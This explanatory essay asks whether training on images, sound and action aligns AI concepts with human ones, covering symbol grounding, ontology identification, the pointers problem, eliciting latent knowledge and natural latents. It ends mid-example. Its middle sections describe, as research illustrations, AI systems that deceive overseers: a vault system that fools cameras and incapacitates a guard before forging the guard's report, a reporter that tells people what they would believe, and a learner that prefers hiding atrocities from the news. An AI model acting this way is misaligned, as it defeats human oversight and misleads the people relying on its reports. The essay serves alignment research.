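# Whether grounding in images, sound and action brings machine concepts closer to human ones

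## Concepts, grounding and what it would mean to narrow the gap

Grounding, in cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI), means tying a symbol or an internal state to the thing it stands for. A child learns the word "lemon" along with the look, smell and taste of lemons, while a language model trained on text alone learns it only from the words around it. Developers now train many models on several modalities, or kinds of input and output, including text, images, sound and robot movements. Some researchers hope that training on more modalities will bring the models' concepts closer to human ones. This matters for AI safety because someone who tells an AI system to avoid harm, or to ask for consent, relies on its concepts of harm and consent matching their own. If the concepts differ, the system may pursue something the person never meant.

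A concept, here, is whatever lets a person or a model group cases together and draw the same inferences about them. Someone with the concept *lemon* can pick the lemons out of a fruit bowl and infer that an untasted one will be sour. A machine that sorted the fruit perfectly but predicted that every lemon would be sweet would have a somewhat different concept.

A neural network encodes its inputs as lists of numbers called representations, and its concepts are reflected in them. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a few thousand numbers specify a point in a space with too many dimensions to picture. Distance works much as it does on a map, but represents dissimilarity, so "lemon" lies near "lime" and far from "lorry". Psychologists can build a comparable space for people without measuring brain activity. They ask people how similar various pairs of things are, then arrange the things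 so that similar ones lie close together. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces this method to work by the psychologist Roger Shepard in 1962.

### The case that words are not enough

The doubt about learning from symbols alone is called the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer itself, not just to the people who read them. In a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, every entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words are about. Harnad thought that learning Chinese from such a dictionary would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their own language and their experience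 of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and he believed a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

Harnad's remedy was to build symbols from the senses. A system would first store copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. It would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once enough elementary words are grounded this way, the system can learn the rest from definitions.

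Harnad's original argument was aimed at rule-following programs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that this target was narrower than that of the philosopher John Searle, whose criticism also covered neural networks. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following rules. Today's language models are neural networks, so Harnad's original argument does not automatically apply to them. But a text-only model still receives nothing except words, and in *Language writ large* (2025) Harnad maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding in sensation and movement. He holds that whatever it gets from text is parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote it.

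The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the worry into an argument about training data. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), written M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things speakers may intend by them. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i. A language model is trained only on expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of them is enough to learn which intents they convey.

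In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and type to each other over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. He manages small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, he has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, and gets by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks her and she begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, he can't help her.

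The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how models behave. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give usable advice about bears, no doubt partly because the internet, unlike the two islanders' chat, contains a lot about them. These successes don't refute the claim about meaning, because it never depended on how well a model can imitate.

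A less famous example in the same paper bears more directly on multimodal training. A model is trained on a large amount of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect them, and is then asked how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping. It cannot connect the question to the picture. Extra modalities help only if the data link them to words. Bender and Koller accept that a model with such data could learn meaning, to the extent that speakers' intents show up in the data.

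### What language already carries

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, replies that philosophers have never agreed that meaning requires direct contact with the world. One theory holds that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference. People understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", for example, even though they can't point to anyone. Another theory holds that words refer through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who saw the thing. Readers can talk about Pavlick's grandmother after reading a sentence about her, and a model trained on human text could be another link in such a chain.

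The experiments she describes are more informative than the philosophy because they test whether models learn the right structure from text. In one, her group showed language models a few colour words paired with actual colour values, then asked them to name other colours. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of red and pink, the largest models could name a distant colour such as navy well above chance, though far from perfectly. They had already learned how colours relate to one another from text, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to actual colours.

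People born blind provide the best-known human evidence. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that blind participants often disagreed with sighted ones about colour facts, according to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. Quite a few thought polar bears were black because black absorbs heat better. But blind and sighted participants made the same judgements about how likely two bananas, or two stop signs, were to share a colour. They also agreed about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a spiky green gem. These results are nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke supposed, which was that blind people could learn colour facts by rote but would miss any deeper understanding.

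Some of this knowledge is present in the statistics of language. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, computed representations of words from the words that appear near them, and recovered associations such as red with hot and blue with cold. These associations predicted the answers of both blind and sighted English speakers. Most of the signal came indirectly, from words that appear near the same other words, rather than from words that appear side by side.

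*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half the objects were things that people make colourful for a reason, such as a fairy tale book, and half were things like an instruction manual. The study compared the answers by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sighted participants' answers correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.72 on average, and blind participants' answers correlated with that same group's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with each group's at about 0.5, so learning from text gave the model much, but not all, of the agreement found between people.

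There are two reasons for caution. The paper describes its GPT-4, a version from June 2023, as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 as a model that also accepts images, and a text-only interface does not show what the training data contained. The comparison with blind people is also limited, because they touch, hear, move and live among other people. Their case shows that language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others, but not that it can make up for all of them at once.

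It is also unclear whether seeing is the experience that matters. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a 2025 experiment on colour metaphors in which colour-blind people did about as well as people with full colour vision. Painters did best on unfamiliar metaphors, which ChatGPT struggled with, so working with colour may teach people something that looking at it does not.

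### Four kinds of training

To train a text-only model, developers split a huge body of writing into short pieces called tokens and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, they adjust the network to make the correct token more likely. They usually then train it further on example answers and human ratings. The training text includes many descriptions of sights and sounds, but writers tend to leave out what every reader already knows.

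A caption-matching model learns from pictures paired with text. The best-known example, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, training moves each image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other N − 1. This places images and text in a single space, where a photograph of a lemon lies near the words "a lemon". CLIP does not generate text. Its training data are still pictures that people chose to post, along with the often sketchy text that accompanied them.

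A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and typically answers in text. Developers often join a trained language model to a trained image network with a small connecting network, then train the combination on captions, documents with pictures, and questions about images. Others train on images and text together from the start. In the first design, most of what the model has learned about the world still comes from text. A VLM built this way can be compared with the language model it started from, but the extra training usually adds new text as well as images, so a difference between the two may not be due to the images.

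Robot models also output movements. In the most common method, people steer a robot by remote control while the developers record the camera images, the instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and the arm's changing position. The model learns to predict the next movement. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, started from a VLM and output movements as strings of tokens, as it would a sentence. Such models are trained on examples of what happens when a gripper closes on a cup, which no caption fully conveys. But the examples usually cover a modest range of objects and rooms, and the models learn mostly by copying human-controlled movements rather than by trial and error.

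### Comparing two sets of concepts

Models of these kinds encode things in lists of different lengths, and people do not report lists of numbers at all, so a direct comparison of representations is impossible. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing distances. Each system supplies a table of the distances between every pair of items, and the researcher correlates the two tables. Take three words and some invented figures:

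| Pair | Distance in a model | Difference as rated by people (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.2 | 5 |
| dog, goldfish | 0.5 | 2 |
| wolf, goldfish | 0.8 | 8 |

The model puts the dog beside the wolf, its relative, while the people were apparently thinking of pets. The first step in calculating the correlation is to subtract each column's average, which leaves −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the model and 0, −3 and 3 for the people. Multiplying the columns row by row and adding the products gives 0.9. Dividing this by the square root of the two columns' summed squares multiplied together, √(0.18 × 18) = 1.8, gives a correlation of 0.5. If the people had given 2, 5 and 8, the correlation would have been exactly 1, even though their scale is different from the model's.

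A score of this kind measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar. Researchers use it to compare models with each other as well as with people. Because the score is an average, a model could be entirely wrong about which words are similar to "consent" and still score very well. A hundred words make 4,950 pairs, and any one word appears in only 99 of them, or 2 per cent.

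### Three gaps

"Closer to human concepts" can mean narrowing any of at least three gaps. A similarity gap, which RSA measures, exists when a model and people differ in which things they treat as alike. A boundary gap exists when they differ in which hard cases they place under a concept. An action gap exists when they use the concept differently in deciding what to do.

A system can close the similarity gap without closing the boundary gap. Suppose a model and a doctor each arrange ten patients in a line, from one who has plainly agreed to an operation to one who is sedated and silent, and space them identically. RSA would give a perfect score. But if the doctor counts the first four as consenting and the model counts the first seven, they disagree about three patients, and those are the cases where a mistake is likely. Harnad similarly treated judging how alike two animals look and deciding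 whether an animal is a horse as separate abilities, because likeness is a matter of degree and a category needs a boundary. People who agree on broad comparisons can also differ on finer ones. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows.

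Knowing something is also different from acting on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but blind participants did not use colour when asked to sort the items into groups. A robot might likewise label a wine glass "fragile" every time and still grip it too hard if all its recordings showed people picking up plastic cups. Matching behaviour doesn't prove matching concepts either, since a thermostat and a nurse will both turn up the heating in a cold ward.

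The same caution applies to machines. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that more accurate image-recognition models often agree less with human similarity judgements, and that models with more human-like representations do not always behave more like people. In one experiment they cite, models with high or low alignment with people learned new tasks from few examples more easily than models with intermediate alignment. A correlation between distance tables is therefore evidence about the similarity gap and possibly nothing else. Experimenters have to measure the boundary gap by collecting verdicts on hard cases, and the action gap by giving the system a task and watching what it does.

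## How a goal can miss its object when concepts differ

Anyone who gives an agent a goal relies on the agent's description of the world including what the goal is about. Researchers call the concepts an agent uses to describe the world its ontology. The ontology identification problem is to find the part of that description that matches what the designers had in mind when they wrote the goal. People rarely notice this problem with each other because a person who hears "bring me the lemon" almost always has a concept that picks out the same fruit.

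### An agent that wants diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard example: an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A companion article, *diamond maximizer*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This is a far more precise goal than happiness or fairness, so if designers still can't convey it, the complexity of human values is not the reason. The example also removes most other difficulties by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, a computer that the outside world cannot damage, and no rivals of its own kind.

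Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. They build an agent that models the world as a collection of atoms, each with a number for its type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6. In this model, a carbon atom inside a diamond is a type-6 entry whose list contains exactly four other type-6 entries. The designers write a little code to count such entries and have the agent choose the action with the highest expected count.

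Suppose an agent that counts diamonds using a model of indivisible atoms runs experiments whose results the model can't easily explain. A human physicist would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and nobody has given the agent a rule for it. If the agent switches to a model made of quantum fields, nothing in the new model is labeled "diamond", or even "type 6", the old label for carbon atoms. The code that counts diamonds then returns zero for every possible future, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

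Designers could forbid the switch and allow only models made of indivisible atoms, but the agent would then have to explain nuclear physics without nuclei. The simplest explanation left would be that somewhere an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

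A practical agent would have trouble matching its goal to the right object well before it discovered new physics, because its way of representing things would change. It would describe an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would often find more efficient ways to represent the same things. Further training also changes a neural network's representations, even though the objects represented, such as diamonds, stay the same.

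Rebinding also raises questions that the old goal left open. One is whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The definition in *diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that. Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who think of minds as indivisible wholes can divide the world into persons and everything else. Once they describe minds as made of parts, they have to decide what they owe to an animal that has empathy and can plan but lacks recursive language, and they can't settle that just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

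### When the model could be any program

The agent above stored its atoms in an orderly format, but the problem is worst for an agent whose hypotheses can be any program. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predictions of what its sensors will record. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers every program shorter than *l* bits that runs in less than time *t*. The agent gives most weight to the programs that have predicted best so far.

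The designers know what these programs' outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the bits coming from the webcam, but they know nothing about the steps in between. A successful program might contain a detailed map of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for where to look or what format to expect. Two programs that make identical predictions may have nothing in common inside. Arbital describes one that simulates a whole universe, waits for a civilisation to evolve there, and gets its inhabitants to predict the webcam's output. To count diamonds with that program, someone would have to decode the simulated universe and then the thoughts of its inhabitants, who might not have a word for diamond.

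Showing an agent photographs of diamonds and telling it to seek more of the same doesn't make it seek diamonds, because it would do best by holding photographs up to its own webcam. It is better to allow only hypotheses that represent causes and effects, so that the goal can refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, including the jeweller, the lamp and the camera, so the agent still needs a way to single out the diamond.

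A commenter below the article dismisses much of this as an artefact of the example. In their view, diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which nobody would do with a real system. The commenter argues that a system that learned from experience what a programmer is can use the same mechanism to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics.

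Language models can discuss diamonds as carbon lattices and as stones in engagement rings without losing track of the subject, even though no engineer coded the concept of diamond into them. It is unclear, however, whether they learned the concept of a diamond or of something people take for a diamond, because every example of the first in their training data was also an example of the second. A good fake would satisfy a goal attached to the second concept.

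### Carrying a goal from one model to the next

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) contains the earliest worked proposal for rebinding. It defines an ontological crisis as what an agent faces when it replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. The proposal covers agents whose models have a finite number of states. The agent's utility function U assigns each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. If a function φ translates each state *s* of the new model into an old one, the agent can score *s* as U(φ(*s*)). If the translation instead spreads probability over several old states, the score is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

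The translation φ between the two models' states is not given in advance, so it has to come from the models' structure. De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, such that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict what happens after action *x*, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ, where each T is a table of the probabilities that action *x* leads from one state to another. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

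In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right end of the longer corridor therefore got a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as intended.

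If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right end. The goal left open which of these properties mattered, but using this method gives priority to being next to the right end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says the computation becomes unmanageable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and leaves open what to do if they change. This is a serious gap for multimodal training, in which developers connect a model trained only on text to a camera.

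### What human values are about

The discussion so far has assumed that the designers knew what they meant by diamond. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) drops that assumption. Much of what people care about consists of latent variables, quantities in a model that help explain observations but are not directly observed themselves. Even a tree is a latent variable, because the eye receives only light and the mind infers the tree.

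People's values can't take sensor readings as their inputs. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see a smile, which might be a grimace of pain. People also care about things they will never check, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. The inputs can't be complete physical states of the world either, because people loved their children long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

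Wentworth expresses this with a utility function *u*(X), where X stands for the latent variables in a person's model of the world. The person can't observe X, so they choose the action with the highest expected value of *u*(X), given what they know. An AI system that helps them should raise *u*(X) itself, not just their estimate of it, which comforting lies can raise. But X is defined inside the person's model. If the AI adopts that model, it also adopts the person's mistakes. If it uses a more accurate model of its own, that model may not contain X, as in the extreme case of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

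One of the essay's examples concerns learning from images. An AI system shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. Most of the pictures don't show it, and the rest are mainly shots of news broadcasts. People rank those worlds low, and the system infers that they dislike seeing mass graves in the news. It then favours worlds in which the killing goes unreported. The system learns the wrong thing even though the pictures are accurate and people answer honestly. Ranking the system's actions instead would require people to foresee the consequences, and they would sometimes lack the concepts to do so, as a medieval farmer would if asked about genetic engineering.

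Wentworth thinks some such pointers can work. The concept *tree* picks out a pattern that turns up all over the Earth, and anyone who has studied one tree can predict a good deal about the next. An alien or an AI would therefore have reason to form the same concept independently. In later work on what he calls natural latents, Wentworth tries to establish when two agents can count on sharing a concept.

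### Reporting what is true or what looks true

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recast the problem for neural networks. They regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, and illustrate it with the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera.

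To predict that the video will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the trick somehow. So the developers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two very different reporters would answer every one of those correctly.

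The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that encodes the diamond's location and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. After an obvious burglary, both reporters answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the burglary is too clever for any viewer to detect, the translator still answers "no", but the simulator answers "yes".

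Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the translator. They look for possible failures because they want a method that works however capable the predictor becomes. Errors in the human labels do push training toward the simulator, though, because it reproduces those errors and so scores better than the translator on the mislabeled cases.

Adding sensors gives developers more training cases, but none that separate the two reporters. Suppose people can correctly judge 900 of a thousand burglary plans from the video, and the developers train the reporter on those 900. They then install microphones, which lets people judge 960. The two reporters still agree on every case in the larger training set, because the simulator now predicts what someone who watches *and listens* would believe. They disagree only about the other 40, for which nobody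 has a reliable label. Another sensor might cut the 40 to 10, but those 10 would still lack reliable labels, and the reporters would still disagree only about them.

The extra sensors make the vault safer because fewer tricks will work. But the system searches for plans that look good to people, so it is likely to find the tricks that still work. Sending in a guard has the same weakness as adding a microphone. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

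Developers might do better with evidence that the reporter doesn't predict. For instance, someone could tamper with the vault in ways an ordinary viewer would miss, then label the case. A reporter that imitates that viewer would get such cases wrong. But one that imitates a tireless viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them right and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Even so, Christiano and colleagues recommend withholding some data from the predictor in practice, so that it can't reliably infer what the human evaluators can detect.

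Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The translator should often be simpler than the simulator, because it needs only a dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large and alien enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more from case to case. A simulator could meet that test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

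Christiano and colleagues argue that de Blanc's method also fails in the vault example. If the thief has rigged the sensors so that the robbed vault looks exactly like an intact one, the human model predicts the same behavior for both. The map that best preserves the model's predictions therefore translates "robbed" as "intact".

Under the argument about dictionaries, grounding might help in a way that extra sensors alone do not. If training on images, sound and action brought the predictor's concepts closer to human ones, the dictionary would be shorter, and a preference for simple reporters would be more likely to favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that large models already do most of their thinking in human concepts, and equally possible that some of it is quite alien. They worry most about messy mismatches that can't be described as differences in level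 of detail.

The report requires only that a reporter distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from the alternatives, not that it translate perfectly. For example, the cheerful family on the screen might be automata, actors, or the original family with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The report also suggests how to handle a faulty concept such as *miasma*, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. If ten guests catch an infection at a party, a reporter speaking to someone who believes in miasma should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern the person has noticed. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should not say that miasma was present.

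### What grounding would have to achieve

Closer agreement about lemons would be welcome, but it would not settle these worries. Grounding would have to pass harder tests:

1. People must be able to find the concept inside the model. A simple translation that they fit to clear cases should also work on cases they held back, and ideally on other models.
2. The extra modality must be responsible. A model that has learned from images, sound or action should match people better than a text-only model with comparable training, because text already carries much of what people know about appearances.
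3. The concept must track what is happening and not just what an onlooker would believe. One patient nods because she agrees to the operation, and another nods because she didn't hear the question and wants to be polite. A photograph of either would look the same.
4. The agreement must reach concepts such as harm, person and consent. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, complains that work on natural latents keeps returning to dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and proposes a list of examples that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A model could match people on the oranges and be no help with the monogamy.
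5. The concept must make a difference to what the system learns to want. A model with more human-like concepts should need fewer human judgements to learn a value, and should then act on it.
6. The match must survive further training, new sensors and unfamiliar situations. It must also hold up when a system searches for adversarial inputs, meaning cases that score well on the concept without being what people meant by it.

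## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

An agent that wants diamonds loses its goal when its new model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to them. Designers would like a guarantee that every new model will contain a counterpart, but the agent's design can't provide one, because designs differ and training keeps changing them. John Wentworth thinks the guarantee might come from the world. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts are so much more useful than others for making predictions that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

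### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of something that keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it. A flask of gas contains too many molecules to track, but an engineer predicting how the gas will affect the rest of an engine needs only its temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions soon scramble the other information about the molecules. Similarly, a gear is made of a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation.

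One part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that good predictors share concepts. A real system can't track the position of every atom, so it has to keep a summary, and the information worth keeping is whatever affects many distant things. Wentworth set out a plan for checking this in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, which led to a small experiment on a randomly connected network of variables. He took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the information linking them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. When he compared another region, two of three dimensions stayed the same.

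A separate claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use. The network experiment doesn't support this, because nobody has everyday concepts for parts of a random network. Wentworth points to how quickly people learn words. A child can learn what "dog" means from a few examples, even though those examples fit countless ways of grouping things, so the child must have been considering only a small number of those groupings.

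Some commenters doubted the plan. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by picturing how a third island moves against the stars. The island is sometimes imaginary, and some anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge. Another suggested distinguishing a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that low-dimensional summaries work well for prediction, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of them. Only the unique version would ensure that people and machines end up with the same concepts.

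Wentworth accepts that minds differ in which concepts they have, since people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural concepts are discrete, with no other natural concepts in the gaps between them. If so, two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow have the same one, and a rough indication of it is enough to identify it exactly.

A multimodal model that has to predict English captions for pictures has to learn the categories English speakers use, whether or not those categories are natural. If the model then agrees with people, the agreement may come from the captions rather than the pictures.

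Applying the hypothesis to AI safety requires the further claim that the inputs to human values are among the shared concepts. These inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Values are what people want for those things and how they weigh one against another. Two neighbours can have the same concept of a tree and still disagree about whether to fell one.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compared human values to the branching patterns of trees, because both are properties of a natural kind of object rather than objects themselves. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form. He later explained that this figure was about the inputs to values, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions.

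Some inputs may also be more natural than others. A commenter on Wentworth's plan expected the hypothesis to work better for trees than for justice, because the human concept of justice depends partly on people's social instincts and evolutionary history. Such a concept can still become useful for prediction if enough influential people act on it. An alien studying human courts would need some concept of justice to predict their rulings, even if it had no other use for one.

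### A guarantee for two agents

Whether the hypothesis is true is mostly a matter for experiment. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a narrower result about when translation is certain to be possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These could be two patches of a photograph or two samples of a gas. Each agent explains the observables with latent variables of their own, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The result involves three conditions:

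- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- Mediation: each agent's latent accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂. Once Bob knows Λᴮ, for example, seeing X₁ doesn't help him predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Alice can work out her latent from either observable alone, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

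A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature comes close for two well-separated samples of gas in the same container at equilibrium. A physicist can measure it from either sample, and once she knows it, the positions of the molecules in one sample don't help her predict the positions of those in the other.

The theorem assumes agreement and mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. If her latent is a function of Bob's, anyone who knew the value of his could in principle calculate the value of hers.

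To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Bob knows the value of his latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, since otherwise learning one would reveal the other. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same result, compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X₁ and X₂, so any information found at both ends must have passed through it. This half of the proof assumes that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, but doesn't assume that Alice's does.

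Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can work hers out from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone too. But redundancy is necessary only to guarantee translation whatever latent Bob chooses. If his experience has been similar to hers, they may share many concepts that aren't redundant.

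The same awkward choice shows that the guarantee can be weak in practice. If X₁ is a film and Bob's latent is the entire film, then whether the film contains a dog is a function of his latent, but calculating that function means recognising dogs in films. The theorem ensures that a translation exists, but the translation may be long or hard to find, so the theorem does not rule out the long dictionary that Christiano and colleagues worried about.

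Wentworth and Lorell also give a less formal reason to expect simpler translations. A natural latent is the smallest mediating variable, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it as an intermediate step. They also cite the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, which suggests that different neural networks largely converge on common representations.

### Two long runs of coin flips

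Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow for errors. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when she sees only one observable. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent once Bob knows his latent. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

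In the paper's worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. X₁ is a run of 1,000 flips and X₂ is another 1,000. Suppose Bob's latent is the exact bias. It mediates perfectly, because once he knows the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first run can't improve his forecast of the second. Suppose Alice's latent is whichever side came up more often in the first run. She can almost always tell this from the second run too, since a coin that gives 700 heads in one run is very unlikely to give 400 in the next.

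Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They check the 0.058 with a rough estimate. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the two runs are likely to disagree only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. About 6 per cent of coins are in that range. For those coins, either side is about equally likely to win, so the entropy is about 1 bit, and the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

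So nearly all the uncertainty is about a few borderline coins. Similarly, two agents could agree almost perfectly, on average, about what counts as consent and still disagree about the case of the sedated patient.

If Alice knows only that a coin favours heads, her latent is redundant, because either of two runs of 1,000 flips would reveal it, but it is too crude to be a natural latent. She could still learn a lot about the second run by checking whether the first had 550 heads or 950. The coin's exact bias is too fine, since no run of 1,000 flips reveals its tenth decimal place. The natural latent is the bias to a reasonable precision. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* illustrates this with a die rolled in two runs of 1,000. If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

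The exact total of heads in both runs would not work either. Knowing it, Alice could subtract the first run's heads to get the second's, so the two runs would be far from independent. If each run were a single flip, there would be no good natural latent, because neither flip carries enough information about the bias, just as a photograph can carry too little information about whether two people are married.

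### A video and its transcript

Suppose X₁ is a silent video and X₂ is a transcript of what the people in it say. In the video, a woman in a park hands a man a small terrier's lead. In the transcript, she tells the dog to be good, and the man confirms that he'll bring it back on Sunday, as they agreed last week.

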